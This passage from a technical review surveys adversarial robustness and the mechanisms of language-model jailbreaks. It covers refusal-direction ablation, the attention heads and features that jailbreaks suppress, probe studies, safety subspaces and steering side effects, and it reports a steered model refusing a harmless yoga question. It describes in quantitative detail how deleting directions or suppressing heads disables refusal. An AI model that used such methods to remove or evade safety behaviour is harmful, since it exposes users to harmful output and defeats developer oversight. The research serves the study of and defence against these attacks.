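Three features with shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter count as 2.8 because they are not equally active. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition. Adversarial training lowered superposition when the task was hard or the network small, but raised it when the task was easy and the network had spare capacity, even though the network became more robust. Bereska and colleagues saw both patterns across several types of network and three image datasets, and conclude that the simple version of the superposition explanation is wrong. Their measure doesn't show how the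 overlapping features are arranged, so robust networks might still store more features in a safer arrangement. The results are evidence against the idea that a network must always give up features to become robust.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled the overlap in part of a real classifier by training vision transformers, image classifiers with the same design as language models, with a narrow layer just before the output. For each successful attack, they measured how far it shifted the scores of classes other than the true one and the target. They compared these shifts with a prediction from the overlaps in the last layer. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with attacks of 2/255 per pixel.

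| Dimensions before the output | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of side effects with prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

With 2 dimensions, the overlaps closely predicted the side effects. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The same pattern can appear without a narrow layer. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, a vision transformer effectively used 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

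However, widening the last layer removed four fifths of its overlap and hardly improved accuracy under attack. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability isn't simply a result of reduced capacity, because capacity clearly affected clean accuracy. The result also means that overlap in the last layer can't be the main reason the widest network is vulnerable. Features may still overlap in the earlier layers, which the experiment didn't change, or the attacks may exploit something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary, since an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change.

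### Which features does a robust network give up?

If adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding features, the loss of useful capability depends on which features it discards. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this with the same toy network of 100 features and 20 dimensions. He labelled 30 features robust in advance and multiplied them by 6, and labelled the other 70 non-robust and multiplied them by 0.2. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at each of four levels of sparsity. At two of these levels, a network trained on the same data without adversarial training dropped none.

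The design made this result very likely. Attacks were a tenth as long as the average input, so their length was about 1 or more, while a non-robust feature never exceeded 0.2. An attack could therefore be several times larger than any non-robust feature. Dropping these weak features also added little to the network's loss. The loss is the squared error, so losing a strong feature adds 900 times as much to it as losing a weak one of the same relative strength. Elimadi describes the labels as an approximation and warns that results can be sensitive to the ratio between the two amplitudes. He also chose the four levels from the range where adversarial training had made a difference.

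The task has no classes either, so a feature can't be non-robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, which depends on labels. The experiment does show that adversarial training can make a network discard features that are too weak to survive an attack, even when it had been able to represent them. Whether this reduces useful ability depends on what the weak features are for. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, the weak features together predicted the label more accurately than the strong one.

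### The same weakness without crowding

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, describe a weakness that a network can lose without losing any features. They studied a two-layer network whose inputs each contain about k features out of a possible d, all at right angles to one another. They proved that after ordinary training, the weights of a neuron that has learned feature j look roughly like

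vⱼ + (k/d) × (a weighted sum of all the other features)

The paper calls the second part a dense mixture. Its weights have the same form as those of an overlapping feature, (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), but a lack of space can't be the cause, because every feature has its own dimension. The mixture comes from gradient descent, the usual training procedure. Each step adds a little of the direction that correlates with the label on average, which in this task is a blend of all the features.

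Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an ordinary input of length one changes the mixture's contribution by at most about k/d, because it contains few features. An attack of the same length along the mixture changes that contribution by about k/√d. When d is 10,000 and k is 28, these changes are 0.003 and 0.28, so the attack has about a hundred times the effect. The mixture adds almost nothing to accuracy on clean inputs, but because of it, attacks can reduce the network's accuracy to nearly zero.

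Adversarial training removes the mixtures while changing the weights only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the resulting network is nearly perfect on both clean and attacked inputs, so in this setting it becomes robust without losing any real features. The setting is also an example of vulnerability without superposition, which supports the view that superposition isn't necessary for vulnerability.

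The theory fits real networks only in part. In AlexNet and a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, most neurons pointed in much the same direction before and after adversarial training, as the theory predicts. But the ResNet's clean accuracy fell from above 80% to just above 65%, while its accuracy under attack rose from zero to above 42%. Adversarial training evidently either did more than remove useless mixtures or removed them imperfectly. The theory also assumes that a network has room for every feature, so it doesn't show how much of the weakness in a network without that room could be removed with little loss of useful capability.

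### The price of removing overlaps

When the weakness comes from crowding, deleting a single direction cannot remove it. In the example with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each of the 99 other features supplies about 1% of the false signal. Deleting the direction of one of them removes that 1%, but it also removes a useful feature and weakens the reading of every other feature by about 4%, the square of the typical overlap. The remaining 99 features then share 19 dimensions, so they are slightly more crowded.

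The defender can't delete the overlaps one at a time either. A toy network of this size has 2,000 weights, which determine 10,000 effective connections between features, so changing one connection changes others. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note, describes the unwanted connections as "essentially noise" that doesn't improve the network's performance and may harm it. These connections should largely disappear if someone could retrain the network with a separate dimension for each feature. They are hard to identify in the existing network because, in the more realistic of the note's toy models, the wanted and unwanted connections are similar in size. Testing every connection between ten million features would take 10¹⁴ tests.

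The overlaps are useless in themselves, but they make room for features that may be useful, so removing them reduces how much the layer can store. For n features spread evenly over m dimensions, an attack of a given length can change a feature's reading by up to √(n/m) times that length. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is 2.2. Halving the number of features lowers it only to 1.6. Lowering it to 1, where overlaps no longer add to the attack's effect, requires dropping 80 of the 100 features or making the layer five times as wide.

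Stevinson and colleagues eliminated successful attacks in the toy classifier by giving it one dimension per class, which widens the network instead of removing overlap at a fixed size. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats it as unresolved whether overlap can be reduced at a fixed capacity without losing performance. Adding width may not eliminate overlap in large models, because larger models also seem to store more features.

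A better way of reading the features could reduce the width a network needs. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear reading that works for every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number active at once. Methods that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation need a width that grows only roughly in proportion to that number. But these guarantees assume that few features are active, and an attacker can activate many at once.

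## What do jailbreaks change inside a language model?

Most of the jailbreaks whose internal effects researchers have studied weaken the signal that makes a language model refuse. Information about the request's harmfulness often remains in the activations even while the model complies. Attacks on image classifiers, by contrast, usually strengthen a fragile feature, which a defender could try to delete.

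### How far the image case carries over

An image attack can change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, such as 8/255, and leaves the correct label unchanged. The theorems about robustness and accuracy assume a limit like this, so they don't apply directly to jailbreaks, in which the attacker can rewrite the request, put it inside a story or add pages of other text. A jailbreak also changes whether the model answers or refuses, rather than which label it predicts, and the right choice depends on the developer's policy.

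Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) add in *Jailbroken* that jailbreaks draw out abilities the model already has rather than cause errors. People can usually read a jailbreak and reuse it for other requests. The jailbreak most like an image attack is a suffix of seemingly random tokens that an automated search has found for a particular model.

A jailbroken model must still represent the request accurately enough to answer it, so the attack can't erase the request's content and can only change what the model does with it. An attack on an image classifier, by contrast, makes the model misclassify the picture.

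### Why safety training leaves gaps

Wei and colleagues trace jailbreaks to two properties of training. One is that a chat model is trained to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these objectives conflict. For example, a prompt may tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal then becomes less likely because refusals rarely follow cheerful agreement in ordinary text. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers, so the attack depended on the wording of the opening.

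The other property is the narrow coverage of safety training, which uses much less varied text than the training that gives a model its abilities. A model may therefore understand a request in an unusual encoding or format without having learned to refuse such requests.

Wei and colleagues' attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 succeeded on all 32 harmful requests in a set adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. Those success rates are now out of date, but the argument has held up better. A larger model still has competing objectives, and if its abilities grow faster than its safety training, the training may leave more of them uncovered. The argument also suggests that some attacks rely on abilities nobody would want to remove, such as following instructions. Wei and colleagues studied only prompts and replies, so other researchers had to look for the mechanism inside the model.

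### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues started from a simple contrast. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

They then tested whether refusal depends on this direction by deleting it and giving the model 100 harmful requests. In Llama 3 8B, the share of replies containing a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a separate classifier judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. To test whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, they added it to the activations on harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". They found the same pattern in all 13 chat models they tested, which came from five families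 and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

Refusal depends on the direction less than these figures suggest. Llama 2 normally runs with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that asks for safe answers. In a second test, the edited 7B model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of requests without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For the 70B model, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Evidently, something other than the deleted direction could still stop these models from answering. Edited Qwen models behaved much the same with either Qwen's or Llama 2's system prompt.

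It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts already activate it in base models, which have had no safety training and don't refuse. Safety training seems to have linked refusal to a direction that already existed, perhaps one that represents harm or danger.

### What deleting it cost

The table gives the change in benchmark scores after the deletion. WinoGrande tests common-sense reasoning about who or what a pronoun refers to, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods.

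| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | WinoGrande | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | −6.3 | −0.5 | −3.7 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 | −1.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.5 | −1.3 | −3.5 |
| Gemma 2B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −5.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.8 | −1.6 | +0.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −2.3 |
| Average of all 13 models | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | −3.2 |

Most of the changes outside TruthfulQA are too small to distinguish from noise. The exceptions are Qwen 7B, whose scores fell on MMLU and GSM8K, and Yi 34B, whose scores fell on MMLU and WinoGrande. Qwen 7B's 6.3-point drop on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, is large enough to matter, and nobody has explained why it didn't occur in the larger Qwen models.

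TruthfulQA scores fell in every model after the edit. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a good answer rejects the question's premise. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B corrected the premise, while the edited model gave reasons for a cover-up. Rejecting a premise is similar to refusing a request, so the two may well share a direction.

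Part of that loss came from a crude estimate of the direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search for a direction, penalising any that changed the model's answers to harmless requests. Across seven models, deleting the averaged direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the optimised one. The loss shrank by an average of 40% per model.

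Arditi and colleagues computed many candidate directions for each model and discarded those whose deletion changed the model's output too much on harmless prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues found that in many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most of the candidates failed this test. The benchmark results therefore show only that a model has at least one direction that refusal needs and other tasks hardly use, not that every direction involved in refusal is this separate.

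Deletion hardly affects harmless prompts because their activations have only a small component along the direction, whereas subtracting the whole vector r pushes those activations to unusual values. In Llama 3 8B, both edits removed refusal about equally well, but the average prediction loss on the model's own normal replies rose from 0.195 to 0.213 after deletion and to 0.441 after subtraction.

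So this is an exploitable direction that costs little ability to remove, but the attacker is the one who benefits from removing it.

### More than one direction

Later work has kept the finding that one deletion can disable refusal and dropped the idea that refusal has only one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. These take the form of cones:

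r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ zero or more

where the b's are directions at right angles. They found cones of up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the worst directions in a cone became less effective as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported wider cones than small ones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions.

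Deleting one refusal direction can disable refusal even when a model has several at right angles to each other. One reason is that directions at right angles in one layer may not be independent in the next. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted one refusal direction, activations in later layers also moved away from another at right angles to it. They then searched for directions that met a stricter standard, where deleting one doesn't change how strongly activations align with the other at any layer, and still found several in each model. Each was less effective alone than the averaged direction. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of them together disabled refusal more thoroughly than deleting the averaged direction did.

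Prompts can also suppress these extra directions. Suffixes optimised to suppress one of the independent directions did so, and they jailbroke the model 36% of the time. A defender who protected only the best-known refusal direction would leave the others exposed. The number of independent directions is uncertain because the researchers trained all their directions to produce the same target replies, which they had generated with the original direction.

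Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Some of the differences may be noise, because the directions were computed from only 32 prompts of each type. Still, the directions for safety refusals clustered together, and so did those for missing information and missing abilities.

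Steering with any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. As the strength rose, the model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and the trade-off between the two was much the same for every direction. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more context.

Deleting the directions distinguished them better than steering along them did. With the safety direction deleted, the models almost stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to break the directions into features, and found a core set shared by all kinds of refusal, along with many specialised features. Strong steering along any of the directions probably changes the shared features,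 which would explain why steering makes their effects look more alike.

### Harmfulness apart from refusal

Without a jailbreak, a chat model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones. An average over such requests can't separate "this is harmful" from "refuse this", because the two almost always occur together. Successful jailbreaks make it possible to separate the two, because the request is still harmful but the model doesn't refuse.

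Zhao and colleagues studied this separation in 2025 and found that some jailbreaks reduce refusal while the model still encodes harmfulness, according to Swain and Dutta's *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026). Joad and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that the model may encode harmfulness in earlier layers and at the last token of the user's message.

If refusal and harmfulness are separate features, two findings that seem to conflict can both be right. Arditi and colleagues studied a jailbreak suffix that greatly weakened the refusal direction, while earlier researchers had reported that suffixes of this kind hardly affect a model's representation of harmfulness.

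### Quiet heads and a lasting signal

Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix on 128 harmful requests in Qwen 1.8B. Activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the requests had no suffix or a random one of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like activations on harmless requests. The researchers traced the change to attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but when the adversarial suffix was present they drew mainly on the suffix. Because the researchers tested only one suffix on one small model, the result shows a possible mechanism but is little evidence of how common it is.

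In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) repeated the analysis with four families of attack, including suffixes, automated rewrites and prompts filled with many examples. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain request and answered the attacked version, which left a few hundred out of about 10,000 attempts. They compared each head's activation on the two versions and found one group of heads, mostly in the first four layers, whose contribution to refusal fell under attack. Another group, mostly in the middle layers, became more active.

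| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of refused and successful prompts | 176 | 378 |
| Heads that go quiet under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Harmful answers after suppressing 8 of them | 95.0% | 81.6% |
| Harmful answers after suppressing all of them | 99.5% | 83.7% |
| Harmful answers after suppressing as many random heads | 4.0% | 10.2% |
| Fall in the middle-layer signal under attack | 28% | 44% |

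The suppression tests used plain harmful requests, which the models had refused almost every time. Suppressing a few early heads is therefore enough to produce the effect of a jailbreak. Yin and colleagues caution that real attacks may also work in other ways. They ran no ability benchmarks after suppressing the heads, so it is unknown whether this reduced the models' abilities, although the sample replies they inspected stayed coherent.

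The last row, where the middle-layer signal weakened but didn't disappear, is the evidence that the model still detects harm. On its own this is ambiguous, because the signal is an average of absolute values and Yin and colleagues measured it along directions they had derived from the refusal direction. The signal could partly reflect something other than detecting harm.

A detector they built gives better support. It uses selected activations to classify prompts as harmful or benign, with no further training. With activations from Qwen 7B, it scored 0.907 out of 1 on the WildJailbreak set of jailbreak prompts. Classifying prompts by whether the same model refused them scored only 0.483. The model's activations therefore contained much of the information needed to identify the attacks, but the model failed to act on it.

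Yin and colleagues also measured which words caused the split. The words of the harmful request affected both groups of heads about equally. The words the attacker had added pushed the early heads down and the middle-layer heads up, each by about 1.5 standard deviations. The attacks therefore seem to add a signal against refusal, while the model processes the harmful content much as before.

### How ordinary features hold safety features down

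Swain and Dutta looked for the source of such a signal at the level of single features. They used transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that rewrite the computation of one part of a layer as a sum of learned features. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt. A feature may be inactive because nothing in the prompt calls for it, or because other active features are holding it down. To tell these apart, they calculated

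suppression of f = Σ |dₛ·e_f| aₛ

where dₛ is the direction that an active feature s writes, e_f is the direction along which the transcoder reads feature f, and aₛ is the activation of s. The sum covers only the features for which dₛ·e_f is negative. This has the same form as interference between overlapping features. Swain and Dutta didn't test whether the overlaps are accidents of crowding or something the model learned because it was useful.

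The researchers first identified features that refusal depends on by setting candidate features to zero one at a time. Zeroing the most important one turned 82.5% of the refusals tested in Gemma 3 4B into harmful answers, while the highest figure in Qwen3 8B was 53.8%. They then had another model rewrite refused requests, for example as fiction or technical documentation, until the target model answered, and compared the same features on the original and rewritten requests.

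Of the 30 features tracked in three chat models, 20 became less active under the jailbreak, and suppression increased for 19 of those. The clearest case was in Qwen3 1.7B, where suppression of one feature quadrupled and its activation fell by 80%. In Qwen3 8B, only six of the ten features became less active. The most important feature for refusal in Gemma 3 4B became 16% more active under attack, so a jailbreak doesn't necessarily suppress the features that are essential for refusal.

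Swain and Dutta tested whether suppressing a safety feature causes harmful answers. They left the refused prompts unchanged and amplified only the features that suppress that safety feature.

| Change inside the model | Average change in the safety feature | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Suppressing features × 2 | −24% | 9% |
| Suppressing features × 4 | −35% | 18% |
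| Suppressing features × 8 | −42% | 29% |
| Random active features × 8 | −6% | 5% |

Jailbreaks increased the suppression of the most affected features by about two to four times, but increasing it by that much changed only 9% to 18% of refusals. Jailbreaks presumably succeed more often because they weaken several safety features at once. Consistent with this, restoring a single feature to its normal level on a jailbroken prompt rarely brought the refusal back.

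In Swain and Dutta's illustration, the features that suppress the safety feature are features for storytelling. A defender who deleted them might stop the suppression, but would probably also make the model worse at writing fiction.

### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

If every jailbreak changed the same features, a defender would only need to protect those features. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods on five models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the attempt would succeed. On jailbreak methods included in the training data, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three of the models and at least 70% for the other two.

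The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn and tested the probes on the missing one. Average accuracy was usually below 70%, and for many probes it was worse than guessing. Ministral 8B, which had little safety training, was an exception. When a probe does worse than guessing, the pattern it learned to associate with success can predict failure for the new method.

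Non-linear probes, which can detect combinations of features that no single direction captures, transferred about as badly as linear ones. But when Kirch and colleagues adjusted activations to change a probe's prediction, using non-linear probes raised or lowered the rate of harmful answers more than using linear ones. The researchers used only settings that left MMLU scores roughly unchanged, so the comparison doesn't show how the adjustments affect abilities that MMLU doesn't test.

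These results are evidence against a simple jailbreak direction that all methods share, but they don't rule out a shared mechanism. A probe learns whatever separates successes from failures in its training data, which may be the style of the attack rather than the change inside the model that makes it succeed. Two attacks could reach the same early attention heads by different routes, and a probe trained on one route would miss the other. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

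One small study contradicts the emphasis on suppression. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) mapped how features influence one another in Llama 2 7B while it processed 30 attacks, of which four succeeded. Success correlated with how much the strongest paths of influence changed (a correlation of 0.46) but had no clear relation to the number of suppressed features (−0.13). When the researchers set to zero the three features that had emerged most strongly in the successful attacks, the model still did not refuse any of the four.

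The result on suppression is weak evidence against Swain and Dutta because the two studies made different comparisons. Wagle and colleagues compared each attack with a harmless prompt, such as a request to explain photosynthesis. Safety features are unlikely to be active on a harmless prompt, so this comparison can show little suppression, and in 23 of the 30 pairs the count was zero. Swain and Dutta compared an attack with a refused version of the same request, which can reveal a weakened safeguard.

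Four cases is also a very small sample. An edit that restored refusal half the time would still fail in all four about one time in 16. One case is informative anyway, because the attack had produced only three new features, so the edit removed all of them, and the model still didn't refuse. Removing the features an attack visibly adds may have no effect if the attack has already suppressed the safeguard in another way.

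### Which kind of exploitable direction do jailbreaks use?

A jailbreak can strengthen a direction that favours a harmful answer or weaken one that the safeguard depends on. The evidence for weakening is strongest for suffixes found by automated search and for automated rewrites of a plain request. It includes experiments that reproduced the effect by suppressing the safeguard directly in models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Most of these models have 1 to 9 billion parameters and none has more than 72 billion, so the largest current models could differ.

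When a jailbreak rewrites a request, strengthening some features and weakening others seem to be stages of one process. Framing a request as fiction strengthens features for fiction, which then suppress safety features. Role-play and dictated openings probably depend more on strengthening, because they add a reason to comply. This fits Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, and He and colleagues' finding that jailbreak prompts combine strengthening with weakening.

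If safety training never covered requests in unusual encodings, those requests may not activate the model's safety features at all. The attacker would then not need to suppress those features, and there would be no harmful direction to delete. None of the studies of model internals tested this explanation separately.

Deleting directions is therefore a poor defense against most of the jailbreaks studied so far. The defender needs to keep the directions that these attacks weaken, and the model probably also uses the directions they strengthen for fiction, technical writing and following instructions. A detector can instead use the harm signal that survives these attacks, which requires no deletion.

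## Do safety behaviour and general ability share the same internal directions?

Deleting the refusal direction hardly changed MMLU and GSM8K scores in most of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, so at least one direction that refusal depends on is nearly separate from general ability. Researchers who examined hundreds of directions at once found heavy overlap between safety and general ability. Both findings can be right, because one direction can be nearly orthogonal to everything a model uses for maths even if the larger set of directions that safety training changes is not.

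### Removing the main directions of a safety update

The broadest evidence for overlap comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. They first examined weight updates, which are the weights after training minus the weights before it. They computed one update for ordinary alignment training, which turns a base model into a chat model, and another for training on safe answers only.

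They then split each matrix of the update into simple patterns ranked by size, each with its own direction, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. If the k highest-ranked directions are the columns of U, then UUᵀ projects any later update D onto them. This allows two edits:

keep only the part along the main directions: UUᵀD

remove that part: D − UUᵀD

Ponkshe and colleagues produced the later updates by training the safe models further on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They added the edited updates to the safe models, then measured the models' harmfulness, which another model scored from 1 to 5, and their accuracy on GSM8K.

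The share of the weight update that lay along the main directions was about the same for maths and harmful training, and no larger than the share along random directions. If the main directions were specific to safety, harmful training should have changed the weights along them more than maths training did. But changes along the main directions had more effect than changes of the same size along random ones, raising accuracy more after maths training and harmfulness more after harmful training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and have no special connection to safety.

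The most practical test used training data that was 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers. A defender would want to remove what the model learned from the harmful answers and keep the maths. Removing the main directions lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. Accuracy fell faster than it did when removing random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so targeting the safety update gave no advantage. The table shows how three Qwen 2.5 models scored when they received only part of the mixed update.

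| Share of directions kept | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: harmfulness | 3B: accuracy | 3B: harmfulness | 7B: accuracy | 7B: harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 | 61% | 1.47 | 74% | 1.30 |
| 25% | 53% | 1.65 | 64% | 1.58 | 75% | 1.56 |
| 75% | 57% | 1.91 | 68% | 1.76 | 75% | 1.68 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 | 73% | 1.99 | 81% | 1.96 |

Accuracy and harmfulness did not change in exact proportion. With a quarter of the directions, the 1.5B model kept 6 of the 13 points of accuracy it had gained but only a sixth of the added harmfulness. The 7B model kept 1 of its 7 points and about two fifths of the added harmfulness. The trade-off was good in the smallest model but bad in the largest, so a defender couldn't rely on it. The harmfulness scores also stayed near the bottom of the scale, which makes small differences hard to interpret.

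### Measuring overlap between sets of directions

Perhaps some other set of directions is specific to safety. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the updates with each other. For each pair, they took enough of the main directions to account for a chosen share of each update and calculated

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² ÷ min(k₁, k₂)

Here the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets of directions, k₁ and k₂ are their sizes, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each entry is the cosine of the angle between a direction in one set and one in the other. The overlap is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if the smaller set lies entirely inside the larger. For two single directions, the overlap is the squared cosine, which is also the fraction of a feature's reading that a deletion removes. An overlap of 0.3 therefore means deleting the larger set would weaken readings along the smaller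 one by 30% on average. Random sets in d dimensions have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂) ÷ d.

All the overlaps were above chance, and the strongest was between the updates from maths training and harmful training, even though one might expect harmful training to overlap most with alignment, which it undoes. Maths and harmful training both start from the same chat model, which may explain some of the similarity. This explains less well why, in the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped more with maths training than with harmful training.

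Ponkshe and colleagues then applied the same measure to activations. They ran 5,000 maths prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts through each model and recorded the activation at the last token. If harmful prompts had their own region, the two harmful sets should have overlapped more with each other than with the maths prompts, but in some cases they overlapped less.

But this test can miss an important difference. Suppose every prompt has a component of 10 along a direction common to all text, and a component along another direction u that is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones. The main directions of the two sets are then proportional to (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 99/101, so the overlap is 0.96, yet the sign of the component along u separates the prompts perfectly. Subtracting each set's average first wouldn't help, because that would remove the difference.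 The activation results are therefore good evidence that harmful and harmless prompts share most of their large directions, but they do little to rule out a single direction that tells the two apart.

### Weights and circuits that refusal needs

*Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su et al., 2026) examined methods meant to find a model's "safety region", the weights or neurons that matter most for refusing harmful requests. The study ran each method on ten sets of harmful requests and divided the number of components on all ten resulting lists by the number on at least one. Identical lists would score 1. Most scores were between 0.28 and 0.72. When components that also ranked highly for ordinary requests were removed from the lists, the scores fell sharply, from 0.62 to 0.16 for neurons in Llama 2 7B.

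The lists can share most of their neurons and still score low, because a neuron has to be on all ten to count as shared. If 80% of each list were common to all ten and the other 20% unique to it, the score would be only 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 10 × 0.2) = 0.29. The drop is better evidence of overlap between safety behaviour and general ability. Evidently, the model also uses many of the neurons the lists agreed on for ordinary requests.

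*SafeSeek* (2026), by contrast, found a small circuit on which refusal depends. Removing that circuit from Llama 3.1 8B raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% but largely preserved general ability.

The two results are compatible if refusal is a series of steps, all of them necessary. The model has to understand a request, recognise that it is harmful and then decline it. It uses the first step for every request, while the last may depend on a few specialised parts. Disabling any one step stops refusal, so a single specialised step is enough to make refusal removable with little loss of general ability, even if ordinary tasks use all the other steps.

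### Three tests of what steering changes

Steering gives another way to look for overlap, because a vector that affects two behaviours shows that they are connected. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé ask whether steering changes only what it is meant to change, a property they call specificity. They divide it into three tests:

- General specificity: does the model keep its fluency and its ability on unrelated tasks?
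- Control specificity: does it keep closely related behaviour that should stay the same, such as refusing harmful requests when the aim is to reduce over-refusal?
- Robust specificity: does it keep that related behaviour under attack?

The study used five methods to reduce over-refusal in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The training examples included refusals of harmful requests so that the models would keep refusing them. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. All scores are out of 100, and each method's effect is the change in points.

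| Method | Harmless borderline requests answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 84 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
| Difference of averages | +8 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| Optimised vector | +4 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
| Probe combined with optimisation | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
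| Deletion at right angles to refusal | +9 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell from 55 to between 25 and 36, a relative loss of 35% to 55%. The relative loss in the other three models was 8% to 30%. Testing only general ability and plain harmful requests would have missed most of this damage.

Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, where jailbroken harmful requests lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above zero, and a plain harmful request scores 5, a jailbroken one 1 and a harmless borderline one 0.5. If steering lowers every score by 1.5, the model still refuses the plain harmful request (3.5), but it now answers both the borderline request (−1) and the jailbroken one (−0.5).

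The last method in the table is the closest to what a defender of this kind would want. It finds a direction for over-refusal, removes its overlap with the direction for genuine refusal, and deletes the resulting direction from the activations. Safety under jailbreaks still fell by 25 points. Making the deleted direction orthogonal to one known refusal direction evidently doesn't protect everything that refusal depends on.

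These results show overlap between two kinds of refusal, and much less between refusal and general ability. Only the optimised vector in Qwen 2.5 7B changed scores significantly, lowering MMLU by 29 points and GSM8K by 17. However, each test had only 500 questions, so the drops of 7 and 8 points that two methods caused on MMLU in Llama 3.1 8B did not count as significant. For those two methods, the claim that ability survived is weaker than the lack of significance suggests.

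### Steering that weakens refusal by accident

A steering vector can affect refusal even when it was built for an unrelated purpose. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness in six models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. It changed factual knowledge only slightly.

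Vectors that pointed against the refusal direction made jailbreaks easier. In five of the six models, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the smallest model, it explained 2%.

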